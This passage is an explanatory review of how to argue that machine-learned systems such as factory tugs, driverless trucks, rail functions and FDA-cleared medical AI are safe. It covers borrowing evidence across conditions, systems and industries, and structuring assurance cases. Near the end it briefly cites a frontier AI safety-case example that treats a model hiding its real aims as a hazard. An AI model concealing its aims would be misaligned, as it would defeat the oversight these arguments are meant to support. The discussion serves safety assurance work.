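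In their example, an autonomous vehicle has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer, with the same software. The claim is that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor states these beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the failure rate in winter is at most 1 in 10,000, and the same chance for summer.
- There is a 90% chance that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. The reason is that difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones.

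With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 0.899. The paper estimates that those winter scenarios have the same effect as about 120 summer ones, so one summer scenario counts as much as about eight winter ones.

More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse. The table below splits the assessor's belief into four possibilities, weighted to match everything the assessor stated. The last column shows the weights after 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios.

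| Possibility | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 84.7% |
| Unsafe only in winter | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |
| Unsafe in both | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4.1% |
| Unsafe only in summer | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 11.2% |

The winter record is strong evidence against the vehicle being unsafe in both seasons. But it is fully consistent with the vehicle being unsafe only in summer, so that possibility becomes slightly more probable.

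The table also casts doubt on the published figures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues present their result, 89.9%, as the lowest confidence that any belief consistent with the stated ones could give, but the weights above are consistent with the stated beliefs and give 84.7%. Without the winter record, the same kind of check gives 82.7% instead of the paper's 84.4%. On these numbers, the winter record adds at most two percentage points, compared with five and a half in the paper. The paper leaves out its proof, so it is hard to tell where the difference comes from. The idea of partial credit still holds, but anyone who uses the method should recalculate the numbers first.

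The example also covers only an unchanged vehicle, with software updates left to future work. Zhao and colleagues had suggested the same link between beliefs about the failure rate before and after a change, including for a thoroughly retrained component. The mathematics would be the same for a new detector, but the assumption of "no worse" is harder to justify for a retrained network than for a sunnier season.

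### Could the new conditions be worse?

Going from "fewer difficult scenarios" to "90% confident that summer is no worse" is a judgement. The count includes only the kinds of difficulty that somebody has already listed, and summer may bring others.

Suppose the vehicle fails in 1 in 2,000 difficult scenarios and 1 in 20,000 easy ones. If 14% of winter scenarios are difficult, its winter failure rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. If 9% of summer scenarios are difficult, the rate falls to about 0.9 in 10,000, which supports the assessor's belief. Now suppose that 2% of summer scenarios involve something that never happens in winter, such as children running through the spray of a fire hydrant, and that the vehicle fails in 1 in 200 of them. The summer failure rate is then about 1.9 in 10,000, much higher than in winter, even though the share of known difficult scenarios has fallen by about a third.

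A short survey of the new conditions can easily miss such a case. If an observer watches 500 encounters in a new hall and never sees a particular situation, it could still make up 0.6% of encounters under the 3/p rule. If the tug's detector missed 1 in 10 people in that situation, this alone would produce 6 misses per 10,000 encounters, six times the claimed limit.

An assessor can also ask how earlier predictions of this kind turned out. Ten correct predictions out of ten would justify a probability of about 0.92 for the next one, just as ten successful products did. This holds only if the company checked each prediction with enough data to notice a deterioration. Ten updates without complaints are not evidence for that probability if nobody checked.

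### Checks before relying on an old record

If the manufacturer wants to use records from Hall A for the same tug in Hall B, it should first find out what has changed, including anything changed unintentionally. A digital fingerprint of the model file shows whether the file is identical. If the model runs on a supplier's server, the manufacturer can send it the same few thousand test images every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. A difference shows that the model or something around it has changed, though the test could miss an update that affects only unusual images.

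The next step is to compare conditions in the two halls. The manufacturer can log the lighting, the floor, people's clothing and posture, and how close they come to the tug. Averages matter less than situations that are common in Hall B and rare or absent in the record from Hall A. If 3% of the people in Hall B ride scooters and nobody did in Hall A, the old record contains no evidence about that 3%, however many encounters it includes. People who work in Hall B should help list the conditions to compare, since the engineers know mainly the difficulties they met in Hall A.

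If the detector is new, the manufacturer can replay old recordings through it as test data. Suppose the manufacturer saved the images from 30,000 independent encounters and knows where the people were. If the new detector finds all of them, that directly supports the claim of fewer than 1 miss in 10,000, at least for the old camera and conditions. The recordings must not have been part of the new detector's training data, because a network may do well on pictures it has learned from. If the developers want to train on some of the old data, they should set the rest aside first.

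Replay works less well for a whole vehicle. If the new software brakes a second earlier than the old software, the people around the vehicle would have reacted differently, and the recording can't show how. Replay also can't test the new software on encounters that the old system never recorded. If the old tug saved images only when it detected somebody, the people it missed are not in the archive, and a new detector that would miss the same people will pass.

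The Michigan test was a replay of this kind that checked the model's scores against the hospital's own patients. It put nobody at risk and used records the hospital already had. A hospital could do the same before it shows doctors any alerts.

Finally, the manufacturer can run a limited trial in the new conditions, with an attendant beside the tug. After changes to a machine-learned component, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend limited deployment, extra tests and an analysis of the change's likely effects. A trial of 3,000 encounters takes 15 days and, if the detector misses none, supports a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000. It would expose a detector that works badly in Hall B, as Epic's model did in Michigan. But if the miss rate had only doubled, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the tug would still have a 55% chance of completing the trial without a miss.

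## Can experience with a different system or industry support the claim?

Often the only long operating record belongs to a different machine. Suppose another company's tugs have carried linen through hospitals for five years without injuring anyone, and the manufacturer wants to use this record as evidence that its new tug in Hall A is safe. This argument by analogy requires the two systems to share the features that cause or prevent harm, and the manufacturer must show that the known differences between them don't matter.

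The hospital record looks much less useful once the manufacturer goes through those features one by one.

| Feature | Hospital tugs | New tug in Hall A | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 4 km/h | Up to 6 km/h | At the same weight, the new tug carries 2.25 times the energy, so it needs its own brake and impact tests |
| People | Nearly all upright | Some kneel or step out from behind racks | The hospital record contains little about kneeling people |
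| Detection | Laser scanner | Camera and neural network | The scanner's successes are no evidence about the network |
| Backup | Bumper that cuts the drive | The same bumper | The record counts only if the bumper has had to work |

The bumper is the most promising feature, since both tugs have the same one. But if the hospital tugs have never touched anyone, their five years without injuries are almost no evidence that the bumper would protect someone.

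Evidence of failures transfers more easily between systems than evidence of safe operation. If a hospital tug had hit a porter who was bending over a laundry basket, the manufacturer should test its own detector on people who bend, even though the detector works differently from a laser scanner. If the analogy turns out to be wrong, the manufacturer has only lost a day to testing, whereas wrongly relying on the hospitals' good record may put a dangerous tug into use.

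### Reference systems on the railways

European rail law contains a formal version of this argument. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that makes a significant change to a railway can show in three ways that the risk from a hazard is acceptable:

- It can follow a code of practice that the rail industry widely recognises and that is relevant to the hazard.
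- It can compare the new system with a reference system, meaning an existing one that has proved acceptably safe in use.
- It can estimate the risk explicitly and compare the result with criteria from European or national rules.

The company chooses the method, and an independent assessor checks that it applied the method properly. A reference system must meet four conditions:

1. It has already proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will happen.
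2. It has similar functions and interfaces.
3. People use it under similar operational conditions.
4. People use it under similar environmental conditions.

If an older system meets all four conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable for the new system too. The company can then take its safety requirements from the older system's safety analyses or records. Where the new system deviates, the company must show that it is at least as safe, using another reference system or one of the other two methods. If it can't, it must add safety measures.

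The first condition requires the older system to be acceptable by present standards, which people easily forget in an informal analogy. An old level crossing with a spotless record can't serve as a reference if nobody would approve it today. What counts as "similar" is still largely a matter of judgement. The rule is stricter when a company wants a second assessor to accept an earlier assessment of the same system, as the conditions of use must then be the same.

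It is hard to find an AI train function that could meet these conditions. For example, a train might run without a driver on an open railway line by using a camera system to look for people on the track. Driverless metros have run for decades, but mostly on closed track and without needing to recognise people, so they lack this function. A human driver performs it, but with eyes and hands instead of a camera and a brake command. The company would have to show that the camera system is at least as safe as a driver, which requires knowing how often drivers fail to see someone in time.

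The best reference would be an earlier AI system that did the same job. The Australian rail consultancy Acmena reports few practical uses of AI in safety-critical rail functions. It cites a review of 141 studies on AI in railways from 2010 to 2022, of which 57% concerned maintenance and inspection and only 5% autonomous driving and control. Copenhagen plans to make its suburban network fully driverless by 2030. The press has called the system AI-driven, but Acmena found nothing on the website of Siemens, the supplier, to confirm that it uses AI. So there is probably no safety-critical AI train function yet that another railway could use as a reference.

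Codes of practice are little help either. According to Acmena, the 2023 rail software standard EN 50716 marks AI as "Not Recommended" in systems with a safety integrity level. The company would have to estimate the risk explicitly, and the strictest failure rate in the regulation is one per billion operating hours, which is far too low for anyone to demonstrate by running trains. The first railway to get such a function accepted will therefore need other arguments, such as a low speed limit or an independent backup. Once the function has a good record, later railways could use it as their reference, and their own systems could then serve as references for others.

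### Substantially equivalent medical devices

American medical device law has allowed chains of this kind for fifty years. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on the market. A device qualifies if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics as the predicate. If the technology differs, the intended use must still be the same, and the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can request clinical data only when it considers them necessary for the comparison.

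Nearly all medical AI reaches the American market this way. The software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026, and 96.2% had 510(k) numbers. Unlike a rail reference system, a predicate doesn't need a record of safe use. The FDA may have cleared it only because it resembled an even older device.

Kim traces one such chain for WRDensity, a program that uses AI to assess breast density on scans. The FDA cleared it in 2020, and the FDA's records of its predicates go back to 1991. Some of those predicates contained no AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, examined the chains behind AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third originated from devices without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially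 in radiology. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* describes three intensive care products whose predicates were meant for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

More recent predicates are closer to the new devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 159 of them through the 510(k) route. The companies cited 141 different main predicates, 91 of which contained AI, and the median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years.

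But many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose each device finds 2 percentage points fewer cases than its predicate, a difference that a study of a few hundred patients could easily miss. If the first device finds 95% of cases, the tenth after it will find 75%. These figures are invented, and accuracy may well have risen along real chains. Comparing every new device with a fixed standard, such as the same set of test images, would reveal a gradual decline that comparisons with the predicate alone would miss.

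#### Does similar technology mean similar behaviour?

Kim's main objection is that the comparison of technology doesn't work for neural networks. A catheter's width and flow rate largely determine where doctors can use it safely, so a second catheter with the same dimensions should behave similarly. A neural network's design doesn't determine what it learns. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers trained four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some learned features appeared in all four networks, but others appeared in only one.

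Replacing conventional software with a neural network also seems to raise a different question of safety. A network that marks tumours can fail because its training images came from the wrong patients, but a program that only adjusts the brightness of a scan has no training images. The FDA has nevertheless accepted many comparisons between AI and non-AI devices, which Kim considers a very permissive reading of the law.

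A defender of the 510(k) route could reply that companies also test their products, so the comparison of designs is only part of the evidence. Kim writes that the route requires no testing, but Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, say that it requires some. They object that such tests don't predict how well a device will work in practice.

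The published test evidence is thin. Of the 168 devices in Almarie and colleagues' study, 49 had public summaries that gave both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only about half of their summaries described any part of a study, and six reported a randomised trial. Among the 323 summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Under the 3/p rule, testing a device on 300 patients without a mistake would support only a claim of fewer than 1 mistake in 100.

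Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34, and only three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival. They searched for trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some trials. A device can also be accurate without such a trial. But when a company compares its device with an earlier one (the predicate) that has no outcome data, the comparison doesn't provide any outcome data either.

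Testing a model on patients from elsewhere matters because accuracy often drops. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 radiology models, 70 of which did worse on external data. For about half of the models the drop was 5% or less, but for a few it was over 20%.

#### What recalls reveal

If the comparison with a predicate lets weak products through, some of them should later be recalled. Two studies tested whether AI devices with less clinical evidence had more recalls: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026).

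| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues | Ren, Fraser and Caiani |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Devices with weak evidence | No reported clinical validation | Missing information about clinical studies |
| Effect of weak evidence | 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the hazard of a recall (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

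Both estimates are in the same direction, but the interval in the second study includes 1, so its data are also compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information is associated with a higher chance of recall, which is a stronger claim than their result supports.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues also found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. That comparison is biased against AI devices, because many are too new to have had a late recall. In the survival analysis, which allows for this, 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so the risk in the first year was almost three times the yearly average for the next four. A trial before clearance might have caught some of these early problems.

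Recalls are an imperfect measure of how well the AI works. Lee, Kramer and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, but Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI part of a device. A recall rate of about 5% also doesn't show that the other 95% of devices are safe, because a company can't recall a product for errors that nobody notices, such as a missed bleed on a brain scan.

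### Earlier products from the same process

A company can also argue from its development process instead of comparing two products. Suppose it has built ten products in the same way and nobody has found a dangerous fault in any of them. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) treat development as a random draw from all the programs the process could have produced. A share g of those programs is free of dangerous faults, and the assessor wants to know how likely the next draw is to be one of them.

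If the assessor starts with no idea of g, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of drawing ten fault-free products in a row is g¹⁰, so the assessor gives each value of g a weight of g¹⁰ and takes the average:

∫ g¹¹ dg / ∫ g¹⁰ dg = (1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12 ≈ 0.92

The rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for another success after n successes in n attempts. A company would need 98 successful products to reach 99%, more than most will ever build. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, used a more detailed model and also found that even very dependable earlier products raise confidence in a new one "only modestly".

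The rule assumes that the products are comparable. Littlewood and Wright propose treating them as comparable if an assessor, asked to guess in advance which would be more reliable, would have no preference. The products needn't be equally reliable. If nine of the ten earlier products used laser scanners and the new one uses a neural network, most assessors would have a preference, so the rule doesn't apply. Twenty tugs that run the same software count as one product, however many hours they log. The company must also include its failures. If it withdrew two other products because of dangerous faults, it has ten successes in twelve attempts, and the probability falls to 11/14, or 79%.

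The rule also assumes that somebody would have found any faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out that an assessor never knows whether an earlier product was fault-free, only that it hasn't failed so far. The effect can be large. Suppose every faulty product fails dangerously once in 10,000 demands, and all ten earlier products have clean records of the same length.

| Clean demands for each earlier product | Chance that a faulty product would have a clean record too | Probability that the next product is fault-free |
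|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 58% |
| 7,000 | 50% | 83% |
| 50,000 | Under 1% | 92% |

With only 1,000 demands each, the ten clean records hardly improve on the assessor's initial 50%. If the faults are rarer than assumed, even 50,000 demands may be too few.

#### What "fault-free" means for a trained model

Every pedestrian detector will eventually miss somebody. If "fault-free" means free of dangerous faults, as it does for Rushby and colleagues, ten earlier detectors would all count as failures. The rule of succession would then give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of being fault-free, which is far too high.

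The manufacturer could instead count a detector as a success if it misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 in its own target domain. The calculation still works, but the result is weaker because a detector that meets this limit can still miss people. Checking the earlier products also takes longer, since by the 3/p rule each needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Success now also depends on the surroundings, because the same detector could meet the limit in a hospital corridor and exceed it in Hall A.

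Training a detector is almost literally a random draw, since it usually starts from random weights. The manufacturer could train ten detectors from different starting weights and measure how much their miss rates vary. Kim cites tests in which researchers retrained the language model BERT several times with a new random final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. But ten detectors trained on the same images are all affected by the same gaps in the data. If nobody kneels in those images, all ten may miss kneeling people, so ten training runs are much weaker evidence than ten separate development projects.

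The original definition still suits the bumper's controller, which may be simple enough to contain no dangerous faults at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues cite a result for a protection system with such a backup. The probability that both parts fail is at most the failure rate of the main part multiplied by the probability that the backup isn't fault-free. If ten comparable controllers justified 11/12, the tug would fail both to detect a person and to cut the drive on contact in at most

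1/10,000 × 1/12 = 1 in 120,000 encounters,

leaving aside worn or broken hardware. The result allows for the worst case, in which a faulty bumper fails every time the detector does. It does assume that a high miss rate on a given encounter has nothing to do with whether the controller contains a fault, which is reasonable if different teams built the two parts.

### Borrowing from other industries

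Aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power have managed serious risks for much longer than anyone has used neural networks in products. Kim suggests that the FDA could regulate medical AI as it regulates drugs. Companies have to find a drug's side effects in clinical trials because nobody can work them all out from its chemistry. It makes sense to require similar trials for neural networks, since nobody can work out their errors from their design either.

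Krueger and Szajnfarber mapped how aviation and the drug industry deal with particular risks. Their preliminary finding is that the people who control a risk often work somewhere other than where it arises. For example, a drug can interact dangerously with a patient's other medicines, and the doctor and pharmacist do most to prevent this. They infer that people can also reduce AI risks by acting outside the model. The practices they list have rough equivalents for the tug, though each equivalent has a limit.

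| Existing practice | Equivalent for the tug | Where the analogy breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners have two pilots | A bumper that works without the detector | The bumper acts only after contact |
| Mechanics inspect aircraft after set flight hours | Checks of the camera after set working hours | The model's weights don't wear out, but the hall around the tug changes |
| Drug companies run clinical trials | Trials among the usual staff of Hall A | A drug stays the same after its trial, while developers retrain a detector |
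| Regulators monitor drugs after approval | A log of near misses | The detector doesn't log the people it misses |

Failure rates are much harder to apply to a different system than practices are, except for standard hardware. As Acmena describes, railway engineers predict the failure rates of resistors and transistors from industry databases, because parts made to the same specification fail in much the same way under similar stress. No such database could exist for pedestrian detectors in general, because the miss rate depends on the training images, the camera and the people in view. An airliner's accident rate per flight is even less relevant to the tug, because it reflects trained pilots, air traffic control and decades of certification.

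A list of hazards from another industry doesn't have to match so closely. Nuclear engineers worry about one event disabling several layers of protection at once, so the tug's manufacturer could ask whether a flat battery would disable the camera, the brakes and the bumper together. If it wouldn't, the manufacturer has lost only a little time by checking.

Sceptics can argue that experience from other systems and industries doesn't help with AI, because designs that look alike can behave differently, updates come faster than any trial can finish, and older industries have little experience of operating AI. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2025, notes that researchers have worked on AI for nuclear plants for several decades. Moving it into operation is still difficult, partly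 because of the industry's safety culture, the available data and how ready regulators are. The nuclear industry can therefore offer long experience of making safety arguments, but it doesn't have a long record of using AI safely.

These objections rule out borrowing failure rates. They are weaker against borrowing methods, although a method can also lose its value in a new setting, as code coverage does when developers apply it to a trained model. The manufacturer can test a method before relying on it. For example, it could train a detector on images in which nobody kneels, give the detector to a team that doesn't know about the gap, and see whether the method leads them to find it.

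## How do the sources fit together in one argument?

In this invented example, a driverless truck carries containers between the cranes and the storage yard at Port A. A neural network detects people, vehicles and dropped objects in camera images, and the truck brakes for them. A separate laser scanner, which contains no machine learning, also stops the truck if anything is close ahead. Twenty of these trucks have worked at Port A for two years without hitting anyone, and the manufacturer wants to use the same model of truck at Port B.

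The manufacturer has operating logs, certificates, test reports and notes from interviews with dock workers, but it still needs an argument that connects them to a safety claim. Britain's Military Aviation Authority complains in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that military safety cases are too often just a store of evidence, with nothing to link it to the claim. To build this argument, the manufacturer starts with the top claim that the trucks will be adequately safe for people on foot at Port B, which it defines as hitting someone less than once in 100 years. It then splits this claim into six sub-claims.

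| Sub-claim for Port B | Source | Main defeater | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People walk in front of a truck at most 10 times a day | Expert opinion: estimates by dock workers and shift managers | People don't mention forbidden shortcuts | Count people in four weeks of security footage |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000 | Operating experience: 30,000 encounters at Port A without a recorded miss | Port B has snow, and Port A never did | Compare the two ports, then stage tests in whatever is new |
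| The truck stops before it reaches a person it has detected | Brake tests, and a certificate for the braking software | Port B has a steep ramp that ices over | Repeat the tests on the icy ramp with the heaviest container |
| After a miss, the scanner fails to stop the truck at most 1 time in 100 | Standards: the scanner's certificate and failure data | Salt spray blinds the cameras and the scanner together | Spray both at once and count how often the truck stops |
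| Somebody would notice a miss | Field data from a supervised trial | Attendants lose concentration | Place dummies in the lanes without warning the attendants |
| The list of hazards has no serious gaps | Analogous domain: accident reports from ports with human drivers | People may behave differently around driverless trucks | Have a second team write its own list before it sees the first |

A short calculation connects the numerical sub-claims. With 10 people a day and a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector misses someone once every 1,000 days on average. If the scanner also fails in 1 of 100 such cases, a truck hits someone once every 100,000 days, or about 274 years, which meets the top claim.

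But this assumes that the scanner's failures have nothing to do with the detector's. Suppose salt spray blows across the yard 2% of the time. The scanner fails half the time in spray and never otherwise, and half of the detector's misses also happen in spray. Both overall failure rates are the same as before, but the scanner now fails in a quarter of the cases where the detector misses someone, so a truck would hit someone about every 11 years.

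In their templates for Adelard, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two detection algorithms that use different cameras and each find 85% of vehicles. The claim is that both miss a vehicle only 2% of the time, which is roughly 15% of 15% and so assumes that their failures are independent. If both algorithms miss the same vehicles, that figure could be as high as 15%. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) have little doubt that different components in parallel make a system more reliable, but they say it is very difficult to work out by how much. The extra component therefore probably improves safety more than it improves confidence in the safety argument.

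### Two lines of support for one claim

A manufacturer can also support a single sub-claim in two ways. For example, it can support its claim about the detector's miss rate with the record from Port A and with staged tests at Port B using moving dummies. If either would be enough by itself, the claim can still be supported when there is an error in the other. British nuclear regulators expect a similar two-part argument for safety software. One "leg" covers how well the developers built the software, and the other consists of checks by people outside the development team.

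Suppose an assessor gives each of two lines of evidence a 5% chance of being wrong, meaning that it doesn't support the claim. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

Now suppose that 3 points of each 5% come from one shared error. Both lines rely on the same description of Port B, and its authors didn't know that crews who secure the containers work between the lanes at night. The record from Port A then says little about the people the trucks will meet, and the dummies stood in the wrong places. Each line can still be wrong for reasons of its own, with a probability of about 2.06% when the description is right. The chance that both are wrong is

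0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206² ≈ 0.0304, or about 3%,

which is twelve times the figure for independent lines.

| Lines of support | Chance that all are wrong, if independent | Chance that all are wrong, with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 3.04% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 3.00% |

If all the lines depend on the same description, adding more cannot bring the chance that they are all wrong below 3%. Checking the description is more useful. If a night survey of the yard cuts the shared error from 3 percentage points to half a point, the chance that both lines are wrong falls to about 0.5%. Even when both lines are wrong, the detector may still meet the claim, but the manufacturer no longer has a reason to think so.

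Lines of evidence are rarely independent because the same people, data and assumptions usually contribute to all of them. If the engineers who chose the training images also design the staged tests, they may leave out the same situations twice. If the manufacturer uses the scanner's log at both ports to find the people the detector missed, both sets of results omit anyone neither sensor detected. Expert opinion isn't independent evidence either if the experts base it partly on the two clean years at Port A.

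A line of support that works in a different way is more likely to be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider analytic arguments generally stronger than probabilistic ones. Their example is the unfounded fear that a civil reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb. Pointing out that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material is much more convincing than estimating the probability that a meltdown would bring the fuel into a dangerous arrangement. At Port B, the equivalent would be a fence around the truck lanes, with gates that cut power to the trucks when opened. An argument based on the fence doesn't need an estimate of the detector's miss rate. It does rely on nobody climbing over or propping a gate open, so the description of how people behave still matters.

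### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of Claims-Arguments-Evidence, to encourage more sceptical analysis. Its users build an argument from only five kinds of step and write side-claims that state what must be true for a step to be valid.

| Step | In the truck's argument | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion: give a claim a more exact meaning | "Adequately safe" becomes "hits someone less than once in 100 years" | That rate is acceptable |
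| Decomposition: split a claim into parts | The top claim becomes six sub-claims | The six cover every way a truck could hit someone |
| Substitution: replace one object with an equivalent one | A miss rate at Port A becomes a miss rate at Port B | The two ports are equivalent for the detector |
| Calculation: compute or prove a value | 30,000 clean encounters become "fewer than 1 miss in 10,000" | The encounters were independent and the detector didn't change |
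| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to evidence | The log supports "nobody recorded a miss in 30,000 encounters" | The log is complete |

The last two rows are separate because the log supports a claim about recorded misses, but the manufacturer needs a claim about all misses for the safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI evaluation lacks theories for inferring the second claim from the first.

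They expect each step to be generally deductive, so that anyone who accepts the sub-claims and the side-claim must also accept the claim above them. The doubt about whether Port B resembles Port A remains, but it is now written as a sentence that a reviewer can challenge. They also want the steps to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of new information that would change the judgement. That depends on what the people applying the test can imagine, so a team that has never visited the port at night could honestly call its argument indefeasible even if conditions at night would undermine it.

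To find such gaps, authors look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as footage from Port B in which the detector misses a crouching worker. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim. For example, the clean record from Port A would be less convincing if its log included only people the scanner had detected.

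Before an argument is finished, its authors must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk. They keep the refuted ones on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer. Some defeaters have no good answer yet. Bloomfield and colleagues' list for a machine-learned sensor includes the lack of validated models for inferring the sensor's reliability and the difficulty of combining different performance measures. They suggest more sophisticated models for one and further research for both. A manufacturer that can't wait for the research has to accept the doubt or make the system depend less on the sensor.

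Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to ask how much each piece of evidence should change an assessor's belief. Suppose trucks with a good detector had a 99% chance of getting through two years at Port A without an injury. With a bad detector the chance might still be 90%, because the scanner usually stops the truck or people step aside. An assessor who was 50% confident that the detector is good should then be only 52% confident after two years without an injury. If a good detector would pass the staged tests 95% of the time and a bad one 20%, a pass should raise the assessor's confidence from 50% to 83%. These numbers are invented, but estimating them makes authors consider whether a bad detector would have produced the same evidence.

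Some doubt will remain about every sub-claim. The truck's safety argument depends on all six being true, so small doubts can add up to a large one. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%, or about 26% if the errors were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a worst-case calculation of doubt as one option. The simplest version adds the doubts together, so a manufacturer that wants 95% confidence in the whole argument can allow only about 0.8% doubt about each sub-claim.

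### Arguing about the whole system

In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby mainly discuss safety frameworks for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They warn that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use techniques that are too weak, or fail to explain its claims to the public. They are particularly concerned that people draw the system's boundary too narrowly and examine only the algorithm.

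At Port B, the system also includes the control room operator who restarts a truck after it stops. If the scanner stops trucks for drifting plastic bags fifty times a shift, the operator may get used to pressing "resume" without looking at the picture. The scanner would still pass every test, but it would no longer protect a worker who had stumbled in front of a truck. None of the six sub-claims covers the operator, so the second team should find gaps like this when it writes its own hazard list.

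Aviation provides some evidence that such gaps matter most. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check that its software met the safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. This supports spending more time on hazards and requirements, but aviation's success at checking software doesn't carry over to neural networks. Since testing alone gives very low confidence in a network, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, which is a simpler component, like the truck's scanner, that engineers can assess thoroughly and that steps in when the network fails.

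Habli and colleagues draw the boundary wider still. Their BIG argument, which is short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", is a template with up to four levels:

- The ethics argument covers who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people keep enough control.
- The system argument covers hazards, backups and human operators, both within the intended operating conditions and outside them.
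- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers its requirements, data, training and tests.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

The truck would need the first three levels, and the fourth only if the manufacturer had built the detector on a general-purpose model. The ethics level belongs in the safety argument because the manufacturer has already made an ethical judgement by deciding that one person hit in 100 years is acceptable. The port's owners save money on drivers, while dock workers bear the risk. Habli and colleagues would require the manufacturer to show that no group bears risk without getting some benefit.

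The levels should also connect, so that a hazard in the outside world leads to a requirement for the model. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recommends doses of a drug to raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of the cases the developers examined, while doctors had made one in 3%. The developers added a penalty for large changes during training and gave the model information about the relative change in dose. The revised model recommended a large change in 8% of the same cases. This result shows that the developers reduced a specific hazard, but not that patients would do better.

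The BIG argument is still mostly a structure for others to fill in, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies. They illustrate its four levels with different systems, including a dressing robot, a wildfire satellite and a language model, so the paper doesn't show whether the levels fit together for any one product.

### The dispute about frontier AI

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply similar standards to the safety arguments researchers have drafted for frontier AI. They object that most of these arguments are about whether a finished model is safe to release. The reasoning is roughly that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument.

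They also find too little hazard analysis, and claims that rest on evidence with no reasoning to connect the two. One draft places test evidence directly under the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Adelard's guidance lets authors leave out the argument box if the connection is obvious, but it isn't obvious here, because the testers may have missed an attack, or a more skilled user may get the model to do more than they did.

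The port truck's manufacturer would make the same mistake if it relied only on the truck's two years at Port A. Feakins and colleagues would also ask which hazards the designers considered, what they changed as a result and who will remain responsible until the last truck is scrapped. In their own example for frontier AI, they consider two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its real aims, and set out evidence for each from development, deployment and the period after release.

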